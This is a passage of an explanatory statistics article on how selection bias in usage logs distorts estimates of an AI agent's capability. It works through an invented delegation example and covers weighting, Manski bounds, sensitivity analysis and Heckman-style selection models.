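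All three methods need overlap, which means e(X) must be above zero for every task on the list. A small value is enough in principle, but it makes the estimate depend on very few tasks. In the example with impressions recorded, the 50 unpromising tasks that users delegated each have a weight of 10 and together represent half the list. If the agent had happened to complete 9 of the 30 unpromising hard tasks instead of 6, the estimate would have been 3 points higher. The estimate's margin of error is about 6 points.

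An analyst can start by counting the delegated and kept tasks of each kind. If there are too many features for a table, the analyst can sort all tasks by estimated chance of delegation and check what share falls below, say, 5%. Adding project, programming language and estimated length to the labels makes it more plausible that the recorded features explain users' choices, but it also spreads 450 delegated tasks across hundreds of kinds, leaving many kinds with none.

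Users may sometimes delegate a kind of task even if the log contains no examples of it. If they have a 1% chance of delegating each such task and the list has 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that the log contains none. More data would eventually include some, unless users have a firm rule against delegating those tasks.

Suppose users had delegated none of the 300 unpromising hard tasks. Even with impressions recorded, the log would contain no outcomes for 30% of the list, and weighting the rest would give 78.6%. The analyst could report that figure for the other 700 tasks only, or use a model to extrapolate to the missing group. In the log, routine tasks succeed 90% of the time if they look promising and 60% if they don't. A model that subtracts the same 30 points from the 70% rate for promising hard tasks predicts 40% for the missing group and 67% overall. A logistic model that reduces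 the odds by the same factor predicts 28% and 63.4%. Both models fit the log perfectly, so the log gives no basis for choosing between them. Both predictions for the missing group are too high, since its true rate is 20%.

Researchers who study courts, hospitals and lenders call this the selective labels problem, because a person's decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether defendants reoffend before trial only if it releases them. Some defendants may not be eligible for release, so there are no similar released defendants to weight more heavily. Lenders have the same difficulty with applicants they turn down. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova,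 2021) notes that lenders' remedies, known as reject inference, include reweighting and extrapolation.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' judgement to fill in some of the missing outcomes. They first predict the human decision, which is possible because the data include every decision, even where the outcome is missing. Where the predicted chance of seeing an outcome is below 5%, they assume the experts were right and fill in the outcome the experts expected. They then weight the remaining cases as usual. In the example, this would count all 300 unpromising hard tasks as failures and give an estimate of 55%, which is 6 points too low because the agent would have completed 60 of them.

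They tested the method on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. With partly invented outcomes, a model trained only on the calls that staff had chosen to investigate was inaccurate on the calls they had confidently screened out. Using the staff's judgements as the missing outcomes fixed this, but the invented outcomes had been designed to make those judgements correct. With the real outcomes, the method did not change overall measured accuracy, probably because staff had confidently screened out very few calls.

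The assumption that consistent experts are right is weaker for agents than for hotline calls. Users often keep tasks for reasons such as speed or practice, so even a unanimous refusal to delegate may not mean they expect the agent to fail. Colleagues can also share an outdated belief about what the agent can do. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, acknowledge that shared mistakes can look like expertise and that the data alone can't distinguish the two. They offer a way to check whether a predicted decision depends on several experts or mostly on one. A firm could use this to tell a team-wide view about database migrations from the habit of the one developer who handles them all.

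### Why a larger log doesn't help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of an unweighted average. For a usage log, it is

observed rate − capability = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where f is the share of tasks that users delegated, σ is the standard deviation of success across the whole list, and ρ is the correlation between delegation (D) and success (Y). With a capability of 61%, σ is √(0.61 × 0.39), or 0.488. In the example, ρ is about 0.36, so the error is 0.36 × 1.106 × 0.488, or 19.4 points. The formula involves no assumption about how users choose. It is a rearrangement of the averages, and it holds as long as the recorded outcomes are correct.

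It also gives the number of randomly chosen tasks that would estimate capability about as accurately as the log. This is roughly

f / (1 − f) × 1/ρ² = 0.818 / 0.130 ≈ 6.

A firm could therefore have done as well with 6 of the 1,000 tasks picked at random as with its log of 450. The table compares this with the weighted estimates.

| Estimate from the example log | Result | Typical error | Random tasks of equal value |
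|---|---|---|---|
| Observed success rate | 80.4% | 19 points | 6 |
| Weighted by label | 75.5% | 15 points | 11 |
| Weighted by label and impression | 61% on average | 3 points | about 210 |

The number of logged tasks doesn't appear in the formula. If the firm grew tenfold and users delegated 4,500 of 10,000 tasks in the same way, f, ρ and σ would be unchanged, and so would the error of 19.4 points. The larger log would still be only about as accurate as a random sample of 6 tasks. But the usual margin of error would shrink from 3.7 points to 1.2, making the wrong estimate look more certain. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

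Delegating a larger share of tasks reduces the error. If users delegated 90% of the list and ρ stayed at 0.36, the error would fall to about 6 points. However, ρ might also change, because the tasks people still refuse to delegate may be the ones they least trust the agent to do.

Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a 2016 US survey and supporting Donald Trump. A correlation that small would still make a poll of 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, only about as accurate as a random sample of 400. It is far below 0.36 partly because f is small. With f at 1% and an evenly split population, the largest possible correlation is about 0.1. Analysts should therefore consider the share of tasks that users delegated before calling a correlation small.

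Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis for 2024 with a 60,000-person survey whose organisers had matched respondents to US adults on characteristics such as gender and race. The survey still underestimated support for Trump. Its 4,222 responses from Texas estimated his share of the vote about as accurately as 19 random responses would have, and its 88 from Wyoming about as accurately as 17. Matching on demographics had much the same weakness as weighting by label in the example, because people with the same recorded characteristics still differed in how likely they were to respond.

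No one can calculate ρ from the log alone, since D is 1 for every task in it. Chooi used the average correlation from the 2016 survey to correct the unweighted 2024 estimates, which reduced their typical error from 13 points to 5. This worked because the correlations in the two elections were similar. A firm that had once measured ρ could try the same correction, but a new model may change which tasks the agent completes before users have changed what they delegate.

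Analysts who weight a log often report a different effective sample size, called Kish's. For the example log weighted by label, Kish's formula gives 398, but the estimate is only as accurate as one from 11 random tasks. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that Kish's figure accounts for the variability that uneven weights add, but not for any selection bias that remains after weighting.

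*Big data, big problems* (2021) replies to researchers who had applied Meng's framework to vaccination surveys. It argues that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose. A usage log that is only as informative as 6 randomly chosen tasks for estimating capability might still reveal that the agent had suddenly begun failing on one project. The paper also notes that the framework leaves out errors other than sampling bias. In a usage log, these would include mistakes in judging success.

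### Tests with randomly chosen songs and coats

Recommender systems, which suggest songs or products based on users' ratings, offer a rare chance to check these corrections against the truth. People mostly rate things they have chosen, much as they delegate tasks they expect to go well. But researchers can also ask them to rate items picked at random, then train a model on the ratings of self-chosen items and test it on the ratings of the random items.

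Schnabel and colleagues first tested the weighting formula on film ratings they had filled in by computer, so they knew every rating and the chance of observing it. For one set of predictions, the true average error was 2.58 stars. The observed ratings, which favoured films people liked, gave an estimate of 1.17 stars. Weighting them using the correct chances brought the estimate back to 2.58.

They then tested the weighting on two sets of real ratings. In Yahoo R3, 15,400 users had given over 300,000 ratings to songs they chose, and 5,400 of them also rated 10 random songs each. For Coat, the researchers asked 290 online workers to shop for a coat in a simulated store, then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. They measured the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings on the random items. Weighting reduced this error by 48% for Yahoo, from 1.891 to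 0.989, and by 9% for Coat, from 1.202 to 1.093.

The researchers had calculated the two sets of weights differently. For Coat, they used only recorded features, such as the shopper's age group and the coat's colour. For Yahoo, they estimated how the chance of a rating depended on the rating itself, which required 5% of the random ratings. To do the same with a usage log, an analyst would need the chance that users delegate a task the agent would complete:

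P(D = 1 | Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1) × P(D = 1) / P(Y = 1).

The denominator, P(Y = 1), is the capability the analyst is trying to estimate. An analyst with a random sample of tasks could estimate it directly, so the Yahoo result shows little about how well weighting works without such a sample.

In a retest, *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of weights on both datasets. Only the weights in the last row used random ratings.

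| Weights | Error on Yahoo R3 | Error on Coat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| Based on the item's popularity | 1.94 | 1.23 |
| Based on a model of who rates what | 1.79 | 1.16 |
| Based on the rating itself | 0.99 | 1.17 |

On Yahoo, weights estimated without random ratings reduced the error by at most 2%, and weighting by popularity increased it. On Coat, the best of these weights reduced the error by 10%, slightly more than weights estimated with random ratings did. These percentages are for errors in predicting single ratings, so they don't translate directly into points of capability, but they suggest that the benefit of weighting by recorded features varies a lot between datasets. In some later comparisons, such as the one in *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025), no method uses random ratings to estimate its weights, so all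 the methods are compared on equal terms.

In *Debias Can Be Unreliable*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) also question how researchers score these methods. The usual test ranks only the few random songs each user rated, whereas a real system has to choose from the whole catalogue. They estimated what share of the songs a user likes would make the top five out of all 1,000 in Yahoo R3. The share was 1.31% for an ordinary model, 0.95% for a model with inverse-probability weights, and 0.75% for a doubly robust one. On KuaiRec, a dataset of short videos with feedback on nearly every combination of user and video, all three scored between 2.5% and 2.7%. Picking the top five is a different problem from estimating an average, so these results are weaker evidence against weighting a usage log than the small gains on Yahoo are.

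## Bound what the log cannot show

Weighting by recorded features gives a single estimate, which is right only if those features account for users' choices. An analyst who doubts this can instead report the range of capabilities consistent with both the log and a stated assumption about the tasks users kept. Economists call this partial identification. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make it less credible. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility.

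### Assume nothing about the kept tasks

Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, derived the widest such range. The one missing quantity, the success rate on kept tasks, must lie between 0 and 1. Putting each extreme into the earlier formula for capability gives

P(D = 1) × P(Y = 1 | D = 1) ≤ capability ≤ P(D = 1) × P(Y = 1 | D = 1) + P(D = 0).

In the example log, the agent completed 362 of the 1,000 tasks, and users kept 550 for themselves. The agent's capability on all 1,000 tasks is therefore between 36.2%, if it would have failed all 550, and 91.2%, if it would have completed them all. These limits are called worst-case bounds, and the true capability, 61%, lies between them.

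The range is 55 points wide because users kept 55% of the tasks. A larger log doesn't narrow it if users keep the same share, and neither does splitting the tasks by label. The bounds are 50% and 93.3% for routine tasks and 15.5% and 88% for hard ones, and averaging them by each group's share of the tasks gives the same overall bounds of 36.2% and 91.2%.

Manski applied the method to a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men in December 1985. Six months later they found 64 of them, and 21 of those had a home. The share of all 106 with a home was therefore between 20% (21/106) and 59% (63/106). An analyst who assumed the missing men were like those found would have reported 33%. *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1990) extended the method to treatments, where nobody sees how patients would have fared on a treatment they didn't get. Delegation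 has the same structure, with the agent as the treatment.

### Assume users keep the less promising tasks

Suppose that, within each kind of task, the agent would succeed on kept tasks no more often than on delegated ones. It would then complete at most 88.2% of the 260 kept routine tasks and 56.4% of the 290 kept hard ones, so the upper bound falls from 91.2% to 75.5%, which equals the estimate from weighting by label. The lower bound stays at 36.2% because the agent might still fail every kept task.

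Some evidence supports this assumption. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers. They consistently kept high-level design, and decisions that needed knowledge of the organisation, for themselves. In a survey, staff reported the smallest productivity gains from Claude on design and planning. One engineer sent throwaway code straight to Claude but did conceptually difficult work by hand.

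The same interviews give reasons to doubt it. Like many of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, some engineers kept tasks that were quicker to do than to explain. One was less likely to use Claude for more exciting tasks. If users keep many easy tasks for reasons like these, the agent might do better on the kept tasks than on the delegated ones.

The upper bound can then be far too low. In the earlier variant of the example, users delegate 10% of promising tasks and 80% of the others. The agent completes 66% of the delegated routine tasks and 22% of the delegated hard ones, so the assumption gives an upper bound of 48.4%, when the true figure is 61%. An analyst who trusts the assumption only for hard tasks can apply it to those alone, which gives an upper bound of 78.5% in the original log.

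Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, call this kind of assumption monotone treatment selection. For a usage log, it means

P(Y = 1 | D = 0, X) ≤ P(Y = 1 | D = 1, X).

Weighting by recorded features is valid only if the two sides are equal. The inequality is easier to defend because the analyst needs to know only the direction of the selection, not its size.

A second assumption in their paper, the monotone instrumental variable, compares success rates across kinds of task instead of between delegated and kept tasks. Suppose users delegate 20% of short tasks, of which the agent completes 90%, and 60% of medium-length tasks, of which it completes 80%. The worst-case bounds on its success rate across all tasks are then 18% to 98% for short tasks and 48% to 88% for medium ones. If the agent does at least as well on short tasks as on medium ones, its success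 rate on short tasks must be at least 48%. This lower bound holds even if users do easy short tasks themselves because explaining them takes too long.

The assumption doesn't always narrow the range. In the example log, both bounds are already higher for routine tasks than for hard ones, so assuming that the agent does at least as well on routine tasks changes nothing. Manski and Pepper similarly found, in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, that aptitude test scores did little to narrow the range for schooling's effect on wages until combined with two other monotonicity assumptions. They also warn that in small samples, bounds that combine several groups tend to be too narrow.

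### Vary how much worse the kept tasks are

An analyst can also run a sensitivity analysis, which means assuming a particular difference in success between delegated and kept tasks, then seeing how the estimate changes as that difference grows. The difference is convenient to express in odds, or successes divided by failures. The agent completed 300 delegated routine tasks and failed 40, for odds of 7.5. If the odds on kept routine tasks are lower by a factor of 3, they are 2.5, which is a success rate of 2.5/3.5, or 71.4%. The table applies the same factor to both kinds of task.

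| Factor | Success on kept routine tasks | Success on kept hard tasks | Capability on all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 93.8% | 72.1% | 81.5% |
| 1 | 88.2% | 56.4% | 75.5% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 39.2% | 68.1% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 30.1% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 20.5% | 57.8% |

A factor of 1 means that outcomes are missing at random within each label, and a factor below 1 means that users keep the tasks the agent is more likely to complete. The estimate approaches the worst-case lower bound of 36.2% when the factors are very large and 91.2% when they are near zero. The true factors in the example are 3.3 for routine tasks and 4.2 for hard ones. Reporting the results for factors from 1 to 5 would give a range of 57.8% to 75.5%, which includes the true 61%.

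Medical statisticians use the same measure when patients drop out of trials. *A mean score method for sensitivity analysis* (White, Carpenter and Horton, 2017) calls it the informative missing odds ratio and defines it as the odds for missing outcomes divided by the odds for observed ones. A factor of 3 therefore corresponds to a ratio of one third.

The factor also measures how well users choose what to delegate. If it is 3, the odds that users delegate a task are three times as high when the agent would complete it as when the agent would fail. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) uses this form of the factor to describe how strongly early Covid testing targeted infected people.

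### Defend the factor with outside evidence

The log fits every factor equally well, so the evidence for one has to come from elsewhere. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends that researchers base such limits on knowledge of the field when they evaluate algorithms used in areas such as lending and criminal justice. A firm has several ways to do this:

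- Ask people who know the work. White and colleagues chose a measure that experts can interpret. A firm could tell its developers that the agent completed 56 of every 100 hard tasks they delegated, and ask how many of every 100 they kept it would have completed. Answers from 20 to 40 imply factors from about 5.2 down to 1.9. The developers may share a mistaken view of the agent, so it helps to ask people who have seen it work on similar tasks elsewhere.
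- Use the reasons for keeping tasks. White and colleagues let the difference depend on why an outcome is missing. If users kept half the tasks of each kind only because they were quick or interesting, a factor of 1 may suit those tasks. With a factor of 5 for the rest, the estimate is 66.6%.
- Compare the factor with the effect of a recorded feature. If the example log had no labels, the difference in task mix alone would create a factor of about 1.6. Someone who proposes a factor of 5 within each label is therefore claiming that users' hunches matter much more than the label does. This comparison can mislead, though. In the example, the hunches really do matter more, and an analyst who capped the factor at 1.6 would set the lower end of the range too high.
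- Rule out factors with implausible consequences. *Markov-Restricted Analysis of Randomized Trials with Non-Monotone Missing Binary Outcomes* (2021) did this for a trial in which some participants missed urine tests. The researchers excluded values that would have made people who missed a test likelier to test negative than people who took one. In the example log, a factor of 20 would mean that the agent could complete only 6% of the kept hard tasks. If it has done much better on similar work, the firm can rule that factor out.

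Often the most useful result is the factor at which a conclusion changes. The claim that the agent would complete more than half of the 1,000 tasks holds unless the factor exceeds about 11. At that point, the agent would complete only 41% of the routine tasks users kept and 11% of the hard ones. To reject the claim, a critic would have to argue that users choose what to delegate that well. The claim that the agent would complete at least 65% is much less robust, because it fails once the factor exceeds about 2.6.

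### Bounds on time horizons

Worst-case bounds are widest for the kinds of task that users delegate least. If users delegate 2% of ten-hour tasks and the agent completes half of those, its success rate on all ten-hour tasks could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. If users delegate less than half the tasks of a given length, the range includes 50%, so the log alone can't show whether that length is shorter or longer than the agent's time horizon.

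The table shows an invented log in which users delegate fewer tasks as they get longer.

| Task length | Share delegated | Success in the log | Range with no assumption | Range if kept tasks do no better | Estimate with a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 90% | 72–92% | 72–90% | 87% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 80% | 40–90% | 40–80% | 69% |
| 5 hours | 10% | 60% | 6–96% | 6–60% | 36% |
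| 10 hours | 2% | 50% | 1–99% | 1–50% | 26% |

The log suggests a time horizon of ten hours. If we assume only that success never rises with task length, the horizon could be anything above 30 minutes. If we also assume that the agent does no better on kept tasks than on delegated ones, the horizon is at most ten hours. A factor of 3 lowers the success rate on 30-minute tasks by only 3 points but cuts the horizon by about two-thirds, to about 3.4 hours.

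Logs reveal least about tasks at the edge of an agent's ability, for two reasons. The first is that users seldom let an agent try tasks they expect it to struggle with. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, more than half of the staff said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. If someone delegated only that much, the worst-case range for what Claude could do without supervision would be at least 80 percentage points wide. The models were much weaker then, so staff may delegate more now, but they are still likely to be least willing to hand over the hardest tasks. The second reason is that Claude tends to struggle most with the complex tasks people do bring, according to an Anthropic economist quoted in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026).

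The second reason is that selection distorts success rates most when they are near 50%. Dividing the odds of success by 3 lowers a 95% success rate to 86%, but it lowers a 50% rate to 25%. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so it is especially sensitive to how users choose tasks.

Epidemiologists had the same difficulty early in the Covid pandemic, when few people had been tested. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) studied Illinois, where about 0.5% of people had been tested by 6 April 2020. Without assumptions about untested people, the possible infection rate spanned more than 99 percentage points. Assuming that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people lowered the upper bound to 51.7%.

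Stoye made the same assumption about untested people but a different one about the accuracy of the tests, and got an upper bound of 27.9%. Also assuming that testing favoured infected people by a factor of at least 3 lowered the bound to 11.5%. When users delegate only a few tasks, an analyst's assumptions about how users chose them and about errors in judging success can likewise affect the range far more than the recorded outcomes do.

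### Which decisions wide bounds can settle

Whether such a range is too wide to be worth reporting depends on the decision. In the example log, the 88 recorded failures mean the agent could complete at most 91.2% of the tasks, which disproves a seller's claim that it would complete 95%. Some statisticians have still thought such ranges too wide to report. William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but later gave them up because they were so conservative, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023).

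Suppose each task takes four hours by hand and an hour of overhead to delegate. By the simple delegation rule, delegating saves time if the agent completes more than 25% of the tasks. Since the agent would complete at least 36.2% of all 1,000 tasks, delating them all would save at least 448 hours compared with doing them by hand.

The firm probably wants to know whether to give the agent the 550 tasks users now keep. Delegating them would waste 550 hours if the agent failed them all and save 1,650 if it completed them all, so the worst-case bounds don't show whether the firm should do it. If we assume the agent does no better on kept tasks than on delegated ones, the most it could save falls to about 1,020 hours, but a loss is still possible. In fact, the agent would complete 45.1% of the kept tasks, and delegating them would save 442 hours.

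Manski describes two rules for choosing when the evidence doesn't settle a question. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case, so here the firm would change nothing. Minimax regret compares the most that each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, and picks the option with the smallest such shortfall, or regret. Changing nothing could forgo 1,650 hours of savings, while delegating everything could waste only 550, so the firm would delegate. If it could split the tasks, it would delegate 75% of them under this rule, because its largest possible regret would then be about 412 hours whether delegation saved time or wasted it. Neither rule is evidence that the agent is good at these tasks. A firm that can't spare the time may reasonably prefer maximin.

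Wide bounds make agents especially hard to compare. Suppose users had also delegated 450 of the same 1,000 tasks to a second agent, which completed 320. The first agent's capability could be from 51 percentage points lower than the second's to 59 points higher. To rank them, an analyst would need stronger assumptions or more data, such as logs from periods when users delegated different shares of their work.

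An analyst should report the range alongside the success rate for each kind of delegated task, and state the assumption behind each bound. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) calls the method principled but warns that researchers who report only bounds can leave out useful information. In the example log, a manager would want to know if all 88 failures had been on hard tasks, but the overall range would be the same either way.

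## Model the unrecorded reasons for delegating

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst has to assume a value for the gap in the agent's success between delegated and kept tasks. Selection models, which economists have used since the 1970s, are an attempt to estimate that gap. They describe users' decisions and the agent's success jointly, allowing for unrecorded factors, such as a developer's hunch about a bug, that influence the decision and also predict the outcome. The estimates depend heavily on assumptions that can't be checked with a usage log.

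### Two equations with linked errors

Imagine that every task has two hidden scores:

delegation score = c + u

success score = a + v

The user delegates the task if its delegation score is above zero, and the agent would complete it if its success score is above zero. The numbers c and a depend on the task's recorded features, so c might be high for documentation and low for database migrations. Everything unrecorded that sways the user goes into u, and everything unrecorded that helps or hinders the agent goes into v. The terms u and v are usually assumed to be jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation r.

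If r is zero, the unrecorded reasons for delegating have nothing to do with success, and outcomes are missing at random. If r is positive, the tasks that users are unusually keen to delegate, given their recorded features, also tend to go unusually well. A negative r would fit users who turn to the agent when they are stuck. (This is a different correlation from the ρ in Meng's formula, which relates the decision and the outcome themselves. In the example log, ρ is 0.36 and r is about 0.55.)

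*Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (Khan, Tamer and Yao, 2025) uses the same pair of equations for bail, one for whether the judge releases a defendant and another for whether the defendant returns to court.

### Heckman's correction for a continuous outcome

The best-known selection model comes from Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, which applied it to women's labour supply. It suits outcomes measured on a scale. Suppose a firm scores the quality of the agent's work from 0 to 100. Tasks with given features have an average quality of m, and individual tasks vary around it with a standard deviation of σ. If these variations are jointly normal with u and have a correlation of r with it, tasks with a particular u score rσu above m on average. Therefore

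average quality of delegated tasks = m + rσ × (average u among delegated tasks).

Users delegate when u is above −c. To find the average of u above that point, multiply each value of u by the height of the normal curve, φ(u), and add up from −c to infinity. The total is φ(c). Dividing by Φ(c), the share of such tasks that users delegate, gives

λ = φ(c) / Φ(c).

Statisticians call λ the inverse Mills ratio. When users delegate 45% of tasks, c is −0.126 and λ is 0.396/0.45, or 0.88. If r is 0.5 and σ is 20 points, delegated tasks would score 8.8 points higher than the full list. The gap would be about 2 points if users delegated 90% of tasks and 17.5 points if they delegated 10%.

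Heckman treated selection bias as an ordinary omitted-variable error. A regression on delegated tasks goes wrong because it leaves out λ, so the remedy is to put λ in:

1. Fit a probit model, which is a regression for yes-or-no outcomes based on the normal curve, to all tasks on the list, with delegation as the outcome. This gives an estimate of c for each task.
2. Calculate λ for each delegated task.
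3. Regress quality on the recorded features and λ, using only delegated tasks. The coefficient on λ estimates rσ.
4. Predict quality for every task on the list from the features alone, leaving out the λ term.

The standard errors from step 3 need adjusting, because λ is itself an estimate.

### A bivariate probit for success or failure

When a usage log records only success or failure, an analyst needs a different model, the bivariate probit with sample selection. Wynand van de Ven and Bernard van Praag introduced it in 1981 in a study of health insurance. Heckman's regression would fit a straight line to the chance of success, so it could predict chances below 0% or above 100%. Heckman's regression suits outcomes such as hours saved or a reviewer's score.

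The bivariate probit works with the chances of the three things that can happen to a task:

- The user keeps it: 1 − Φ(c).
- The user delegates it and the agent succeeds: Φ₂(c, a; r), the chance that both hidden scores are above zero.
- The user delegates it and the agent fails: Φ(c) − Φ₂(c, a; r).

Software searches for the values of c, a and r that make the recorded counts most likely. Capability is then the average of Φ(a) over every task on the list.

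If we ignore the routine and hard labels, the example log shows that users delegated 45% of the tasks, which fixes c at −0.126. The agent completed 36.2% of all the tasks, so Φ₂(−0.126, a; r) must equal 0.362. This leaves one equation with two unknowns, a and r, so every value of r has its own matching value of a.

| Assumed r | Success on kept tasks | Capability | Odds of success, delegated ÷ kept |
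|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 91% | 86.3% | 0.4 |
| 0 | 80% | 80.4% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 64% | 71.5% | 2.3 |
| 0.55 | 45% | 61.2% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 21% | 47.9% | 15 |

Every row predicts 450 delegated tasks and 362 successes, so all five fit the log equally well. We know that 0.55 is close to the truth only because we invented the workplace. As r approaches 1, capability falls to 36.2%, and as r approaches −1, it rises to 91.2%. These are the worst-case bounds, so the model can't narrow them without more information.

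Even with the labels, the log can't determine all the unknowns in a model that lets the label affect both scores. It gives four numbers, a delegation rate and a success rate for each of the two kinds of task, but the model has five unknowns, a c and an a for each kind plus r.

### How an assumed shape can produce an answer

With more features, the software will usually report a single value of r, but that value may come entirely from the assumed shape of the curves. Heckman's version shows this most easily. Suppose users delegate 84% of short tasks, 50% of medium ones and 16% of long ones, so that c is 1, 0 and −1, and λ is 0.29, 0.80 and 1.53. The delegated tasks have average quality scores of 80, 72 and 60. Users' hunches don't affect these averages, so they are also correct for all tasks of each length.

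An analyst assumes that, apart from selection, quality falls by the same amount from short to medium tasks as from medium to long. The delegated medium tasks scored 72, slightly above the 70 that a straight line would give. The only other term in the regression is λ, which also departs from a straight line, so the regression attributes the extra 2 points to selection. The coefficient on λ is −18.4, and the estimated average for medium tasks is 86.7. If the delegated medium tasks had scored 68, the coefficient would be +18.4 and the estimate 53.3. A difference of 4 points in one average moves the estimate by 33 points, even though there is no selection on hunches in either case.

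The model works better with an instrument, a variable that affects whether users delegate but is assumed to have no other effect on whether the agent succeeds. This assumption is called an exclusion restriction. *Adjusting HIV prevalence estimates for non-participation* uses the interviewer's identity as an instrument in HIV surveys. Some interviewers are better at persuading people to take a blood test, but which interviewer someone gets shouldn't be related to whether they have HIV. The test results of people who would agree only if the interviewer were persuasive therefore provide some information about those who refuse.

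In the example workplace, the instrument might be a message suggesting the agent, shown on randomly chosen tickets. Suppose users who see it delegate 90% of promising tasks and 40% of the others. Per 1,000 tasks, they delegate 650 and the agent completes 459. Without the message, they delegate 450 and the agent completes 362. The agent therefore completes 97 of the extra 200 tasks, or 48.5%. This is far below the 80.4% completion rate in the original log, which shows that users had been keeping less suitable tasks for themselves. The model now has four facts and four unknowns, and it gives an r of 0.72 and a capability of 53%.

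The estimate is much closer to the true 61% than the earlier 80.4%, but it is still 8 points off even though the instrument is perfect. The error comes from the 350 tasks that users keep despite the message, for which the model has to extrapolate the agent's success rate. The normal curve implies that success keeps falling as users become more reluctant, so the model predicts 19% for these tasks. The agent would complete 43% of them, because users in this workplace sort tasks into just two groups and most of the kept tasks are no worse than other unpromising ones.

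Khan and colleagues estimate the shape of the relationship from the data instead of assuming a normal curve. Their method recovers how much each feature matters. To estimate an overall success rate, an analyst would still need some tasks that users almost always delegate, because only those show how the agent performs with hardly any selection.

An analyst can sometimes detect an invalid instrument from the log. Suppose an analyst claimed that the routine and hard labels affect delegation but not success. Users delegated 56.7 of every 100 routine tasks and 27.5 of every 100 hard ones, a difference of 29.2. The agent completed 50 of every 100 routine tasks and 15.5 of every 100 hard ones, a difference of 34.5. If the labels had no effect on success, 29.2 extra delegated tasks would have produced 34.5 extra successes, which is impossible. However, many invalid instruments would pass this check.

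### Alternatives to selection models

Pattern-mixture models give delegated and kept tasks separate success rates and average the two, weighted by group size. The unverifiable assumption is then about kept tasks, as with the odds factors in the sensitivity analysis. People who know the work can more easily judge whether the agent would complete 45% of kept tasks than whether r is 0.55, although the two claims are nearly equivalent in the example log.

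The patterns can also divide tasks more finely than into delegated and kept. A firm could ask users to mark tasks they delegate reluctantly, perhaps because a deadline is close, and assume the agent would do about as well on kept tasks. Suppose users in the example log marked the 50 unpromising tasks they delegated. The agent completed 18 of them, or 36%. Applying that rate to the 550 kept tasks adds 198 successes to the 362 in the log, which gives an estimated capability of 56%. The estimate is 5 points too low because users also kept 100 promising tasks, and its margin of error is about 7 points because only 50 tasks were marked. Even so, this simple method does better here than the bivariate probit did with a perfect instrument.

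A shadow variable does a different job from an instrument. It predicts whether the agent would succeed, but once success and the recorded features are known, it says nothing more about whether the user delegated the task. Suppose a variable splits the list into two groups. If the chance of delegation depends only on whether the agent would succeed, each delegated success represents the same number of tasks, w₁, in both groups, and each delegated failure represents w₀. For each group,

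tasks on the list = w₁ × delegated successes + w₀ × delegated failures.

Two groups give two equations, which is enough to find both weights. They play the same part as the weights in Wald's aircraft calculation.

The labels are an obvious candidate, since routine tasks succeed more often. The equations are

600 = 300w₁ + 40w₀ and 400 = 62w₁ + 48w₀,

which give a w₁ of 1.07 and a w₀ of 6.95. Capability would be 362 × 1.07 out of 1,000, or 38.9%. That is 22 points too low, a larger error than making no correction at all. The condition fails because users can see the label and act on it. They delegated 62.5% of the routine tasks the agent would complete but only 48% of such hard tasks.

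A variable that is hidden from users may still not be a shadow variable. Suppose one of the agent's tools breaks on a random half of the tasks. Users don't know, so they delegate 45% of tasks whether or not the tool works. Setting both weights to 1/0.45 then solves both equations, no matter how much damage the fault does, and the method returns the uncorrected success rate. The fault isn't a shadow variable because it is related to delegation among successes. A task the agent completes with a broken tool is probably an easy one, and users are more likely to delegate easy tasks.

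A candidate more likely to work is a cheap second model that attempts every ticket in the background, without showing users its results. If it completes 70% of the tasks the main agent would complete and 20% of those the main agent would fail, regardless of how promising users find them, the method gives exactly 61%. However, a second model would probably also find promising tasks easier. Suppose that it completes 80% of promising tasks and 50% of the others when the main agent would succeed, and 30% and 10%, respectively, when the main agent would fail. The estimate then drops to 46.6%. A firm able to run a second model on kept tasks could probably run the main agent on some of them and measure its success rate directly.

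### Every such model has a rival that fits equally well

The log can't show whether outcomes are missing at random, as Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) prove in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. They start with any model in which outcomes are missing not at random, fitted to the data in the usual way, and rewrite it as a pattern-mixture model, which has one part for the observed outcomes and another for the missing ones. They keep the first part and replace the second with predictions that make the outcomes missing at random. The new model fits the observed data exactly as well as the original, and each fitted model has only one such counterpart.

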